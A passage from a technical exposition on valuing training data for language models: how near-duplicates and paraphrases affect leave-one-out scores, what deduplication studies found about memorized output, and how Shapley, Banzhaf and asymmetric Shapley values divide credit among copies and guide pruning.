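Kazdan and colleagues describe how repeated meanings would reduce the variety of a model's training signal. They divide each gradient into an average part common to all documents, a part due to meaning and a part due to the particular wording. Let $a$ be the share of the variation between documents, measured by squared gradient length, that comes from meaning. If $m$ documents all have the same meaning, their averaged gradient behaves like an average over

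$$m_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{m}{1 + a(m-1)}$$

independent documents. Forty versions of a news report would count as about 8.2 independent documents if $a$ were 0.1, as 2.0 if it were 0.5 and as 1.1 if it were 0.9. Removing one of the forty would lower the count by about 0.04 at $a = 0.1$ and by about 0.001 at $a = 0.5$.

This formula assumes that all versions are equally similar and that documents with different meanings have nothing in common beyond the average. It also counts independent gradients rather than measuring the model's performance, so 0.04 is not a leave-one-out score. But it shows that any one version can become dispensable even when any two are only modestly similar.

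### More close neighbours in larger corpora

Larger models usually train on more text, so each document is more likely to have a close match. To measure how quickly these matches accumulate, Kazdan and colleagues embedded about 190 million documents from the same collection. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model assigns to a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They drew subsets of between 10,000 and 100 million documents and found each document's nearest neighbour by cosine similarity.

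The gap between the nearest neighbour's similarity and the maximum of 1 should shrink as the subset grows. If embeddings pointed in all directions equally often, the average gap for $N$ documents would be proportional to $N^{-2/d}$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions in the embedding. For $d = 128$, the smallest in the study, ten times as many documents would reduce the gap by only about 3.5 percent.

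In the smaller subsets, the gap followed a power law of this kind. In subsets of more than 10 million documents, it shrank much faster than the fitted curve. Close neighbours are therefore more common in large corpora than one would expect from small samples. In a corpus of 44 million documents written by language models, the gap departed from the curve at about a tenth of the size, a sign that synthetic text is less varied.

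Pages made from the same template, or two introductions to the same topic, can have very similar embeddings without being paraphrases of each other. The gradient measurements used translations and artificial edits, so they do not show whether separately written documents with similar embeddings also have similar gradients in a large model.

### Exact repeats as a stand-in

Kazdan and colleagues wanted to know how semantic duplicates affect training but could not afford to train models large enough to treat translations of the same text alike. They used exact repeats instead, which they described as a worst case. They trained models of 34 to 344 million parameters on documents drawn at random, with replacement, from pools of 100,000 to 100 million unique documents. For comparison, they trained the same models on almost entirely unrepeated text.

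Small pools did little harm to the smallest models but raised the loss of larger ones by more as model size grew. The researchers could predict the loss from the amount of computation and the pool size with an average error of 0.77 percent. When they estimated the pool size from nearest-neighbour similarities instead, the error was 0.90 percent.

The experiment shows what would happen if semantic duplicates behaved exactly like copies, but it doesn't measure how closely they do. The growing penalty also doesn't prove that larger models are more sensitive to repetition, because the researchers increased the training text in proportion to model size. A model with ten times as many parameters therefore trained on each document in a given pool about ten times as often. The method of estimating the pool size from embeddings passed its test only for exact repeats, whose similarity is 1. Applying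 it to paraphrases or translations would first require measuring how similar their embeddings typically are.

### Paraphrases and leave-one-out scores in large models

More capable models have more similar gradients for texts with the same meaning, and larger corpora contain more such texts. Together, these findings suggest that leave-one-out scores should fall towards zero as models and corpora grow, even after developers have removed every near-duplicate. This is a plausible inference, but none of these experiments removed a document from a large model's training data, left its paraphrases in place and measured the change.

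The least certain step is the one from similar gradients to low scores. The original's score will be low only if, by the end of training, the model has learned from the paraphrases most of what it would learn from the original. The small-model results suggest that this isn't true of exact wording. In the ridge calculation above, the original would score about 0.05 if the training data also held nine of the best paraphrases, with $\rho = 0.34$. That is five times its score with nine exact copies. The model could depend entirely on the original for individual names, figures and quotations that the paraphrases omit.

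A direct test would need four training sets: one with the original and its paraphrases, one with only the original, one with only the paraphrases, and one with neither. With several training runs on each set, researchers could compare the effect of removing the original with and without the paraphrases present. They would need to test at least two abilities, reciting the original's exact wording and answering questions about its content, because a model trained on the paraphrases could still need the original to recite the text even if it didn't need it to answer the questions.

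## Removing one copy, all but one, or every copy

Experiments on repeated text often delete more than one copy at a time. The resulting change in the model can be many times larger than a leave-one-out score.

Let $f(m)$ be how well a model reproduces a text that occurs $m$ times in its training data, for example the probability that it correctly continues the text's opening. A researcher can remove one copy, all but one, or every copy while keeping the rest of the data the same.

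| Removal | Copies left | Fall in performance |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving one copy out | $m-1$ | $f(m)-f(m-1)$ |
| Deduplication | 1 | $f(m)-f(1)$ |
| Removing the whole cluster | 0 | $f(m)-f(0)$ |

The leave-cluster-out score is the fall after removing the whole cluster. For the taxi article on forty websites, removing one copy leaves thirty-nine pages, removing all but one leaves one page, and removing every copy leaves none.

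In the ridge example with ten copies, the prediction falls by 0.009 when one copy is removed, by 0.409 when all but one are removed, and by 0.909 when every copy is removed. In the coverage model, deduplication, which removes all but one copy, changes nothing because one copy already gives the full benefit. If a model recites a text less often after deduplication, one copy was not enough to produce the full effect.

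Deleting the copies one at a time shows how deduplication relates to leave-one-out scores:

$$f(m)-f(1) = [f(m)-f(m-1)] + [f(m-1)-f(m-2)] + \dots + [f(2)-f(1)].$$

Only the first bracket is the leave-one-out score on the full dataset. If each further copy adds less than the one before, the first bracket is the smallest of the $m-1$ brackets, so the leave-one-out score is at most the deduplication effect divided by $m-1$. In the ridge example this upper bound is 0.045, five times the true score. If later copies add more than earlier ones, the bound does not hold. With two copies, deduplicating the text is the same as leaving one copy out.

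### What deduplication did to memorized output

In 2021, Lee and colleagues found a 61-word sentence about wedding designs that occurred 61,036 times in C4's training set. They trained language models with 1.5 billion parameters on the original C4 and on two deduplicated versions, one without near-duplicate documents and the other without repeated strings of at least 50 tokens. Each model generated 100,000 texts without a prompt. The table gives the share of generated tokens that belonged to a 50-token string copied exactly from the training data.

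| Training data | After one epoch | After two epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Original C4 | 1.926% | 1.571% |
| Near-duplicate documents removed | 0.189% | 0.264% |
| Repeated strings removed | 0.138% | 0.168% |

The tenfold reduction in the paper's summary fits the first epoch, when the reductions were 10-fold and 14-fold. After two epochs they were 6-fold and 9-fold, possibly because the model saw every remaining text again in the second epoch. Another exposure matters more for a text the model has seen once than for one it has seen thousands of times.

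Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, generated a million texts from each of two models and counted the distinct 400-character training sequences in the texts. The model trained on the original C4 produced 1,427,212, and the one trained without repeated strings produced 68,090, about 5% as many.

*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* reports a smaller effect when the researchers prompted models with the beginnings of training texts. Among sequences with fewer than 35 copies in the original C4, removing repeated strings lowered the share the model completed exactly from 3.6 to 1.2 percent. Deduplication helped for sequences with up to about 100 copies but not for those with more. The researchers suspect deduplication missed some variants. Consistent with this, Shilov and colleagues later found many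 near-duplicates in a deduplicated corpus.

These results are less independent than they look, because both later studies tested the models that Lee and colleagues had trained.

None of the three studies measured leave-one-out scores. They compared models after deduplicating every cluster at once, and the clusters in C4 ranged from pairs to a group of 250,933 near-duplicates. Most were pairs, for which deduplication removes just one copy. But the studies measured total copied output, and texts with many copies account for a disproportionate share of it. Suppose a model reproduces a text that has a thousand copies in the training data, but would not if the data contained it only once. Deduplication would stop the model from reproducing the text, while deleting any one of the thousand copies would change almost nothing. Deduplication can therefore greatly reduce memorized output even when every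 document that contributed to that output has a near-zero leave-one-out score.

It is also unclear how many copies of each repeated string remained. Lee and colleagues write that when two examples shared a string, they removed it from one of them. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* describes the same procedure as deleting any 50-token string that occurred more than once. Lee and colleagues give 7.18 percent as both the share of C4's tokens in repeated strings and the share removed, which fits better with deleting every occurrence. If they did delete every occurrence, the comparison measured $f(m)-f(0)$, not $f(m)-f(1)$.

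### Removing every match

Removing every copy requires deciding what counts as a copy. In March 2025, *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* tested several rules. The researchers trained models from scratch on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages, then prompted each model with the first 25 tokens of every training document and kept the cases in which it produced the next 25 exactly. Their main model, with 1.6 billion parameters, completed 151,598 sequences. The researchers then removed these sequences from the training data and trained a new model from scratch.

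When an exact filter deleted only verbatim occurrences of the full 50 tokens, the new model could still complete about 40 percent of the sequences. That figure fell to about 1 percent with a much broader filter, which deleted any passage that shared a run of five tokens with one of the sequences.

Many of the sequences that survived the exact filter came from templates. One was the opening of a genealogy page, with questions about the origin and coat of arms of the Irish McSweeney family. The same website has pages with the same questions about other surnames, so a model trained without the McSweeney text can still learn to complete it from them. Other surviving sequences were citations of online study guides that differ only in the book title and the date. The researchers searched the original training data for texts within about 20 edits of a few randomly chosen surviving sequences, and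 found near-duplicates of every one.

After the five-token filter, most of the remaining sequences were predictable patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. To check this, the researchers gave the remaining sequences to GPT-2 XL, an older model trained on different data, and to a model trained on a separate part of the same web collection. These models completed a larger share of the sequences left by the five-token filter than of those left by exact filtering, as expected if the former were easy to predict.

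The 40 percent and the 1 percent therefore have different causes. The exact filter left near-duplicates in the data, each with some fraction of the effect of an exact copy, so the new model still trained on part of the cluster. The five-token filter removed most of those near-duplicates, and what remained was mainly text that a model can complete without training on any copy. For such text $f(0)$ is well above zero. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* gives a rough idea of this baseline. A GPT-2 model completed about 6 percent of the test sequences from The Pile without having trained on that collection, compared with 40 percent for a GPT-Neo model of similar size that had.

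The exact filter kept 99.95 percent of the tokens, but the five-token filter kept only 69 percent, so some of the fall from 40 to 1 percent may come from training on less text with more gaps in it. The researchers selected sequences that the first model had completed, and a second model trained on the same unfiltered data would probably fail on a few of them by chance. Filtering may therefore not account for every completion that disappeared.

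### Email addresses that occurred only once

Whether a model generates a text it was trained on can depend on its other training data, even when that text has no copies. Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, inserted email addresses into Wikipedia text, each exactly once, and fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on the result. They saved the model after every tenth of training and prompted each saved version to see which addresses it generated.

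The researchers found 177 addresses that became extractable only at a later checkpoint, after the model had trained on other text. For each one, they went back to the previous checkpoint and repeated the next stretch of training without text containing the names in the address. Afterward, only 10 of the addresses were still extractable.

This experiment removed later text that shared names with the addresses, but not the addresses themselves, which the model had already trained on. In the notation above, $m$ stayed at 1 while the partial matches disappeared, and 94 percent of the addresses stopped being extractable. The experiment did not test the effect of leaving out the single occurrence of an address.

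Part of the 94 percent may come from changing the training data, rather than from removing names specifically. In a separate test, the researchers repeated the later training seven times for each of four of the addresses, using entirely fresh data. In roughly 64 percent of these trials, the address did not become extractable, even though no names were deliberately removed. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 94 percent, because the fresh data replaced everything in that stretch of training, while the name filter removed only some of it. A better control would remove the same amount of unrelated text.

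Borkar and colleagues also found that removing text can make other text easier to extract. They removed every address that the model output, fine-tuned the original model again on the remaining data, and extracted a new set of addresses. After four rounds, the same prompts extracted no more. Five models retrained without any removals output fewer new addresses, so random variation between runs doesn't explain the result. Adding addresses could also increase extraction. When the researchers trained on ten times as many addresses, the model output over seven times as many of the original ones. Writing performance as $f(m)$ leaves out such interactions, because it assumes that only the number of copies changes.

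### How reproduction grows with the number of copies

One of several copies has a near-zero score only if $f$ is nearly flat at that number of copies. Kandpal and colleagues measured how often models with 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters, given no prompt, generated 100-character sequences from their training data. The models generated sequences with ten copies about 1,000 times as often as sequences with one copy.

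If the frequency $f(m)$ is proportional to a power of the number of copies $m$, a thousandfold rise from one copy to ten means that the power is 3. Removing one of ten copies then lowers the frequency by $1-0.9^3$, or 27 percent. In absolute terms, each copy adds more than the one before it, and the tenth adds 271 times as much as the first.

Adding copies probably has a smaller effect than the cubic formula predicts. Text that occurs ten times on the web is often a licence or a template, which is easier to reproduce than a typical unique passage. Kandpal and colleagues found that doubling the number of epochs, which doubles the exposures to every text, roughly tripled the frequency of reproduction, whereas the formula predicts an eightfold rise.

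When a model generates text without a prompt, there is also no natural point at which further copies stop mattering. Kandpal and colleagues compare their models with an imaginary one that has memorized its training data perfectly and generates each text as often as it occurs there, so every copy increases the text's frequency by the same amount. Removing one of forty copies of the taxi article would make this imaginary model generate the article one fortieth less often without a prompt, but it would still continue the opening perfectly when prompted.

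*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* used prompts and sequences with between 2 and about 900 copies. The share that GPT-Neo completed exactly rose with the logarithm of the number of copies. If $f(m) = a + b \ln m$, the leave-one-out score is

$$b \ln\frac{m}{m-1} \approx \frac{b}{m}.$$

Deduplicating $m$ copies to one lowers performance by $b \ln m$. This drop is 22 times the leave-one-out score with ten copies and 458 times with a hundred. As $m$ grows, the leave-one-out score shrinks more slowly than in the ridge example, where it falls roughly as $1/m^2$.

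Both of these studies compared different texts that happened to have different numbers of copies. Von Arx and Dieudonné (2026) set the number themselves in *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining*. They divided excerpts from public-domain books into 12 groups, balanced by how predictable the excerpts were, and included each group between 1 and 128 times in the training data. They then trained two models with three billion parameters for one epoch of about 103 billion tokens. One learned to predict text from left to right in the usual way. The other learned mostly from documents rearranged so that a middle section came after the text on both sides of it.

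A 32-token passage counted as extractable if the model gave it a probability of at least 0.1 percent after the preceding 100 tokens. In the left-to-right model, a few repetitions had little effect, then extraction rose, with smaller gains as repetitions accumulated. In the other model, extraction grew roughly linearly over the tested range. With linear growth, leaving out one of 128 copies has the same effect as leaving out one of 64, so the leave-one-out scores don't fall towards zero.

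Von Arx and Dieudonné suggest that the line is straight because the rearranged copies were not identical training examples. The training procedure split an excerpt at different points each time, so a further copy still gave the model something new to learn. Extraction was rare in both models, at about 1 percent of the tested passages for the left-to-right model, and many passages were probably far from fully learned.

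The slow start also appears in other research. *Position* (2026), which argues that researchers should study how models change during training, describes controlled experiments in which true memorization took more than a few repetitions. When a model seemed to have memorized a sequence after one exposure, it was often reconstructing a template or a common pattern. Hedderich (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, studies the Pythia models and attributes the slow start to other training examples, which push the parameters in conflicting directions and make the model forget the repeated sequence. The model therefore needs more copies to retain it.

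The number of copies needed also differs between models, so ten copies may be more than enough in one and too few in another. According to *FictionalQA* (2025), earlier studies consistently found that larger models can memorize text after fewer repetitions. The size of the corpus matters too. *Hubble* (2025) describes an experiment in which models were trained on either 100 or 500 billion tokens with inserted texts, to measure dilution, the weakening of memorization as the rest of the training data grows.

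### An S-shaped curve

A curve with a slow start, a steep middle and a flat end can test the general claim that copies make leave-one-out scores near zero. Take

$$f(m) = \frac{m^2}{m^2+9},$$

which starts at zero, reaches one half at three copies and approaches 1. This is an invented example, not a fit to any of the experiments.

| Copies | Performance | Fall if one copy leaves | Fall if all but one leave | Fall if all leave | Sum of leave-one-out scores |
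|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0.308 | 0.208 | 0.208 | 0.308 | 0.415 |
| 3 | 0.500 | 0.192 | 0.400 | 0.500 | 0.577 |
| 5 | 0.735 | 0.095 | 0.635 | 0.735 | 0.476 |
| 10 | 0.917 | 0.017 | 0.817 | 0.917 | 0.174 |
| 40 | 0.994 | 0.0003 | 0.894 | 0.994 | 0.012 |

Adding a second copy of a text doubles its leave-one-out score. With two or three copies, the scores add up to more than the whole cluster contributes, because each copy makes the others more useful. The score falls slightly below that of a unique text at about five copies, and becomes very small once the model reproduces the text almost perfectly. The claim that near-duplicates have near-zero leave-one-out scores is therefore true only when another copy would barely improve the model's reproduction of the text.

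Such a curve can arise even when each copy adds less than the one before to the prediction of individual tokens. Suppose the probability of each correct token is $m/(m+1)$, as in the ridge example, and the model has to produce 50 tokens in a row. The probability of the whole passage is

$$\left(\frac{m}{m+1}\right)^{50}.$$

The probability of exact recitation is almost zero with one copy, 0.009 with ten, 0.14 with 25 and 0.61 with a hundred. Removing one copy lowers it by 0.003 when there are ten copies, 0.011 when there are 25 and 0.003 when there are a hundred. Per-token measures can therefore show diminishing returns while each added copy still raises the probability of exact recitation by more than the one before.

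This example also shows that a small score does not always mean a copy is redundant. With 25 copies, removing any single copy lowers the probability by no more than about 0.01, but the model is still far from fully learning the passage. The 25 scores add up to 0.27, nearly twice the 0.14 that the cluster contributes. Each copy has a small effect because the passage needs many exposures, not because the remaining copies can replace it.

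### One epoch or many

When a model trains for several epochs, removing one copy removes several exposures. If a second pass over a text has the same effect as a second copy, the leave-one-out score after $E$ epochs is $f(Em)-f(E(m-1))$. The table gives the scores for the S-shaped curve.

| Copies | One epoch | Ten epochs | Sixty epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.917 | 0.998 |
| 2 | 0.208 | 0.061 | 0.002 |
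| 3 | 0.192 | 0.012 | 0.0003 |

A duplicate raises the score after one epoch, but after sixty epochs a single duplicate reduces it from almost 1 to almost zero, as in the coverage model. The table's assumption overstates the effect of repeated epochs, since Kandpal and colleagues found that doubling the epochs increased memorized output by much less than their results for copies would suggest.

The near-zero scores that Zhang and colleagues found after sixty epochs may therefore not carry over to models trained for one epoch. In such a model, a page with two copies may still be on the slow or steep part of the curve.

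## Dividing credit among copies with Shapley and Banzhaf values

Shapley and Banzhaf values give every copy some credit because they average over many subsets of the data, including some that contain no other copy.

In the coverage model, any one copy supplies the cluster's whole benefit $u$. If each example enters the subset with probability $p$, the expected marginal contribution of one of $m$ copies is $u(1-p)^{m-1}$. The Shapley and Banzhaf values both follow from this formula.

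The Banzhaf value weights all subsets of the other data equally. Including each example with a fair coin toss makes every subset equally likely, so $p$ is one half and each copy gets $u/2^{m-1}$.

For the Shapley value, which averages over all orders of adding the data, give each example an arrival time drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. If $x$ arrives at time $p$, each other example has arrived before it with probability $p$, so the average contribution of $x$ is again $u(1-p)^{m-1}$. Averaging over all arrival times gives

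$$\int_0^1 u\,(1-p)^{m-1}\,dp = \frac{u}{m}.$$

A shorter argument is that only the first copy to arrive improves the model, and each of the $m$ copies is equally likely to be first.

| Copies | Leave-one-out score | Shapley value of each copy | Shapley total | Banzhaf value of each copy | Banzhaf total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $u$ | $u$ | $u$ | $u$ | $u$ |
| 2 | 0 | $0.5u$ | $u$ | $0.5u$ | $u$ |
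| 5 | 0 | $0.2u$ | $u$ | $0.063u$ | $0.31u$ |
| 10 | 0 | $0.1u$ | $u$ | $0.002u$ | $0.02u$ |

The Shapley and Banzhaf values agree for a pair of copies. But for the taxi article on forty websites, each page has a Shapley value of $0.025u$ and a Banzhaf value of about two trillionths of $u$, which is too small to distinguish from zero with any feasible number of training runs. Shapley values avoid this problem by giving more weight to very small subsets. Half of each page's Shapley value comes from models trained on less than about 1.7 percent of the data.

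The Shapley value is also simple to compute when further copies keep improving the model. Let $f(m)$ again be the performance with $m$ copies, and suppose that the rest of the data does not affect it. A given copy is equally likely to be added in any position among the copies, so its Shapley value is the average of the $m$ successive gains, $[f(m)-f(0)]/m$. In the ridge example with ten copies, this is 0.091, ten times the leave-one-out score of 0.009. The Banzhaf value is 0.036, because a random subset contains about half of the other nine copies and adding another still helps a little. The ten Banzhaf values add up to 0.36, compared with 0.909 for the whole cluster.

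Averaging can also lower a copy's score. On the S-shaped curve, where the model learns little from one exposure, each of two copies has a leave-one-out score of 0.208 but a Shapley value of 0.154.

### Why identical copies get equal shares

Two of the fairness axioms introduced earlier largely determine how to divide a cluster's benefit. Symmetry gives equal values to examples that contribute equally, and efficiency makes the values add up to the total gain in performance.

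Identical copies always add the same amount to performance, so by symmetry each has the same value $s$. If the cluster were the only training data, efficiency would require $ms = u$, and each copy would get $u/m$. With other clusters present, the proof also needs the linearity and null-player axioms. Linearity lets us split performance into one part per cluster, value the data separately for each part and add the results. In our cluster's part, outside examples never change performance, so the null-player axiom gives them zero and the $m$ copies again split $u$ equally.

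Symmetry depends only on what the examples add to performance, not on who wrote the text, who copied it, or whether one person owns all the copies.

The Banzhaf value satisfies symmetry but not efficiency. Han, Wooldridge and colleagues (2020) explain in *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games* that it instead satisfies 2-efficiency, meaning that if two players merge, the merged player's value equals the sum of their separate values. For example, two copies in a cluster of five have a combined value of $u/16 + u/16 = u/8$. Merging them leaves a cluster of four, in which each member has a value of $u/8$.

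### The copying problem

Equal shares create an incentive to copy if the values determine payments. Suppose one person supplies an original text and another supplies $k$ copies of it. Under Shapley, the original gets $u/(k+1)$ and the copier gets $ku/(k+1)$. Under Banzhaf, the original gets $u/2^k$ and the copier gets $ku/2^k$.

| Copies made by someone else | Shapley: original | Shapley: copier | Banzhaf: original | Banzhaf: copier |
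|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $u$ | 0 | $u$ | 0 |
| 1 | $0.5u$ | $0.5u$ | $0.5u$ | $0.5u$ |
| 2 | $0.33u$ | $0.67u$ | $0.25u$ | $0.5u$ |
| 4 | $0.2u$ | $0.8u$ | $0.063u$ | $0.25u$ |
| 9 | $0.1u$ | $0.9u$ | $0.002u$ | $0.018u$ |

*A Marketplace for Data* (2018) proposes a market that pays sellers according to how much their data improve a buyer's predictions. In one example, two sellers have identical data, and each receives half the payment under Shapley values. If one seller lists a second copy of her data, her share rises to two thirds. The buyer's predictions don't improve, so her gain comes entirely out of the other seller's payment.

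Han and colleagues prove more generally that, when data has diminishing returns and an extra copy adds nothing to performance, a player who splits into two identical players never loses total Shapley value and may gain some. In their three-player example, one player adds 3 to an empty set, 2 on average to a set with one other player, and 1 to a set with both. The Shapley value weights the three cases equally, which gives 2. After the player makes one copy, the weights on its original contributions become 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and the total for the two copies is 7/3. The total rises because copying makes it more likely that one of the two joins early, when it has more to add.

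The Banzhaf weights in this example are 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 both before and after the copying, so the total stays at 2. A second copy would lower the total to 1.5. Han and colleagues call a value replication-robust if players cannot gain by duplicating their own data, and the Banzhaf value meets this condition.

Replication robustness does not protect a text's credit when someone else copies it. If someone with no data of their own copies the original once, their credit rises from zero to half of $u$ under either value, and the original's credit falls by the same amount. Further copies reduce the copier's Banzhaf total, but they also reduce the original's value, so a competitor could use them to harm the original's owner.

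Banzhaf values discourage duplication by leaving part of the cluster's benefit unassigned. If a market sold only this cluster and scaled the values up to pay out a fixed sum, each copy would get $1/(k+1)$ of that sum, as under Shapley.

*Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments* (2019) shows the effect in an experiment with a trained classifier. One party had images of the digits 0 and 8, and the other had images of 2 and 8. The second party then added up to four replicas of its data. With performance measured by accuracy, the total Shapley value of the second party and its replicas rose with each replica, while the first party's fell. In the coverage model, replication could shift only the credit for the shared digit, raising the second party's share of it from half to five sixths with four replicas. The researchers removed the advantage by replacing accuracy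 with another measure of a group's worth, which kept the two parties' totals equal.

### Taking account of which copy came first

Zheng, Chang and colleagues argue in *Towards Data Valuation via Asymmetric Data Shapley* (2024) that symmetry is the wrong axiom when some data derive from other data. They consider a data packager who collects other people's data, duplicates the whole dataset and sells a model trained on both copies. If duplication leaves the model unchanged, symmetry and efficiency give the packager exactly half the value.

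Their method sorts the data into ordered classes. It then averages each example's contribution only over orders in which everything in an earlier class comes before everything in a later one. Within a class, all orders count equally. The values in class $S_k$ therefore add up to what the class contributed on top of its predecessors:

$$v(S_1 \cup \dots \cup S_k) - v(S_1 \cup \dots \cup S_{k-1}).$$

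In the coverage model, an original in the first class gets $u$ and copies in the second get nothing, however many there are.

Zheng and colleagues tested this with 500 images of handwritten digits and a classifier that uses the five nearest training images. They assigned the originals to the creators and one or two full sets of duplicates to the packager. Under ordinary Shapley values, more credit moved to the packager with each set. Under asymmetric Shapley values, the creators' total stayed the same, and the packager received only the small change in performance caused by the duplicates. Performance changed because copying every image slightly alters which neighbours vote.

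The result depends on repetition adding little. In general, the original gets $f(1)-f(0)$ and the copies together get $f(m)-f(1)$, which is how much performance falls when deduplication leaves only one copy. In the ridge example with ten copies, the original gets 0.5 and the other nine share 0.409. On the S-shaped curve, the original gets 0.1 and the copies share 0.817, so most of the credit goes to whoever reposted the text. A language model that needs several exposures to recite an article could produce a similar split.

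The method also requires the correct order in which the data appeared within every cluster. It doesn't require a list of copies, because a copy that adds nothing to earlier data automatically gets no credit. If the Times's page and three republished versions of the taxi article were all placed in the first class, each would get a quarter of $u$, and if a republished page were alone in the first class, it would get all of $u$. Crawl dates are not enough to establish the order, because a crawler may have found a copy before the original.

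Even the correct order of contributions does not show whether later contributors copied earlier ones or worked independently. In another test, three contributors supplied traffic records from July, August and September. The July contributor's value stayed the same when later records arrived, and the other two received credit only for what their records added. Zheng and colleagues regard this as fairer than ordinary Shapley values, under which the July contributor's share shrank. But the August contributor had not copied anything. The same rule would give no credit to a reporter who independently established facts that a rival had published a day earlier.

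### Shapley values from a single training run

In *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, Wang and colleagues avoid retraining by calculating a Shapley value for each training step and adding the results. The simple version described earlier does not reduce the credit for copies in the same step, because it treats their effects as additive. A more accurate version includes an interaction term.

Let $g_x$ and $g_z$ be the gradients of the losses on the training example and the target, $H_z$ the matrix of second derivatives of the target's loss, $\eta$ the learning rate and $B$ the batch of examples used in the step. The credit for $x$ is then approximately

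$$\eta\, g_z^{\top} g_x - \frac{\eta^2}{2}\, g_x^{\top} H_z \sum_{j \in B} g_j.$$

If the batch contains $m$ copies of $x$, the sum includes $g_x$ once for each copy. When the target's loss curves upwards along $g_x$, the deduction grows with $m$. Wang and colleagues describe this as distributing the value among the copies.

However, the sum covers only one batch. Copies in different batches affect one another's scores only by changing the model between steps. If the model has already learned the text from early copies, a later copy has a small gradient and gets little credit. The division of credit then depends on the order in which training used the copies, which may not match the order of publication.

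In their experiments with GPT-2, the interaction term made little difference. They ranked about 320,000 training texts by their contribution to a heavily paraphrased version of one of them. The original's average rank was 32.3 without the term and 32.0 with it. When they used a new text on a similar topic instead of the paraphrase, the original's average rank was 145.6 without the term and 141.6 with it. They did not vary the number of copies, so the discount could be larger for a text that appears several times in one batch. Including the term roughly doubled the training time.

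### Pruning by Shapley and Banzhaf values

A fair division of credit can be a poor guide to which examples to delete. In the earlier example with eight points in clusters of three, two, two and one, the Shapley values are $u/3$ for each point in the largest cluster, $u/2$ for each point in a pair and $u$ for the single point. Deleting the points with the lowest values first removes the whole cluster of three before any point in a pair. The third deletion loses $u$, although four points could be deleted without any loss.

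Like leave-one-out scores, these values are correct only until the first deletion. After two of the three members of the largest cluster are deleted, the remaining one is worth $u$, but it still has the lowest score in the list. Banzhaf values produce the same ranking whenever the clusters are equally useful.

The ranking changes if larger clusters matter more. Brajovic and colleagues consider a test set with the same mix of clusters as the training set, so a cluster's benefit is proportional to its size. Every training point then has the same Shapley value, and pruning by that value is the same as deleting points at random. Banzhaf values still favour small clusters, because the fraction of the benefit credited to each point falls faster with cluster size than the benefit rises.

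On CIFAR-10, Brajovic and colleagues estimated Banzhaf values with either 1,000 or 10,000 trained models and compared pruning by these values with random deletion. Pruning by either set of estimates did better than random until about half the data was gone. After that, pruning with the 10,000-model estimates did much worse than random, while pruning with the 1,000-model estimates remained slightly better. More models should give more accurate values, so the result fits the explanation that pruning by accurate values removes whole clusters, while noise in the values spreads deletions across clusters. This is an inference, because the researchers did not check which images belonged to the same cluster.

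Results were mixed in their benchmark on six smaller datasets. With 5 to 30 percent of the data left, Banzhaf pruning did worse than random pruning at every level on three datasets (nomao, pol and adult) and slightly better at every level on the benchmark's version of CIFAR-10.

Brajovic and colleagues' own method keeps separate scores for each test point. In simplified form, it chooses a set of training examples to keep that maximizes

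$$\sum_j \min(\kappa, v_j),$$

where $v_j$ is the total influence of the kept examples on test point $j$ and $\kappa$ is a cap. Once a test point has reached the cap, keeping another example that helps it adds nothing, so the method has a reason to keep examples from other clusters. In their clustered model, with a suitable cap, it keeps at least one member of every cluster when the budget allows.

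With 5 percent of the CIFAR-10 data left, this method reached 43 percent accuracy, compared with 33 percent for Banzhaf pruning and 32 percent for random deletion. Removing the cap but keeping the same influence estimates severely reduced performance. The estimates therefore contained useful information that was lost in summing them into one number per training example.

### Selecting the highest-scoring examples

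Choosing a small training set from a large pool raises the same difficulty. If a pool contains $r$ equally large and equally useful clusters, every point has the same Shapley value. Taking the $k$ points with the highest values is then a random draw, which, in a large pool, covers on average

$$r\left[1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{r}\right)^k\right]$$

clusters. Bai and Zhi compare this with a greedy method that recalculates what each remaining point would add after every choice. In the coverage model, the greedy method covers a new cluster each time until none is left. With ten clusters and ten choices, it covers all ten, whereas a random draw covers 6.5 on average.

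In their simulation with ten classes, the ten points with the highest Shapley values covered 6.0 of the ten groups, while ten points chosen by a greedy method covered 9.7. A model trained on the Shapley selection was 62 percent accurate, little better than one trained on random points, compared with 90 percent for the greedy selection. The difference was largest when the number of points equalled the number of groups. With fifty points, accuracy was 92 percent for the Shapley selection and 94 percent for the greedy one.

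The pattern also appeared with real photographs. Bai and Zhi calculated exact Shapley values for a nearest-neighbour classifier that used image features from a pretrained vision model. The ten highest-scoring CIFAR-10 images covered an average of 5.3 of the ten classes and gave 43 percent accuracy, compared with 54 percent for random images. Choosing the highest-scoring image in each class raised accuracy to 68 percent. Both selections used the same scores, but the second used class labels to avoid picking several images from one class.

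Clusters of unequal size can reverse the result. Suppose a pool has nine unique points, each counted as its own cluster, and one cluster of 91 copies, and all ten clusters are equally useful. Each unique point has a Shapley value of $u$ and each copy has $u/91$, so selecting the nine highest-valued points covers nine clusters. Nine random points would cover fewer than two on average. The low value of each copy, which causes pruning to remove whole clusters, helps here because nine points cannot cover all ten clusters anyway.

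Covering as many groups as possible can fail badly if the pool contains errors. Bai and Zhi corrupted 30 percent of a pool of CIFAR-100 images with unusual features and random labels. The greedy method filled 97 percent of its selection with corrupted examples because they were unlike everything else, and accuracy fell to 1 percent. Selecting images by how typical they were avoided all the corrupted examples, but accuracy reached only 23 percent. Keeping the more typical half of the pool and then applying the greedy method gave 39 percent.

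## Scoring a cluster of duplicates as one unit

Shapley and Banzhaf values give each copy a share of its cluster's benefit, but many questions don't require shares. Someone who wants to know whether a model learned the taxi article from its training data can treat all forty pages as one unit and ask how the model would behave without them. This takes four steps:

1. Search the training data for pairs of documents that may be duplicates.
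2. Compare each pair more carefully and discard false matches.
3. Group the confirmed pairs into clusters.
4. Estimate how the model would change without each cluster.

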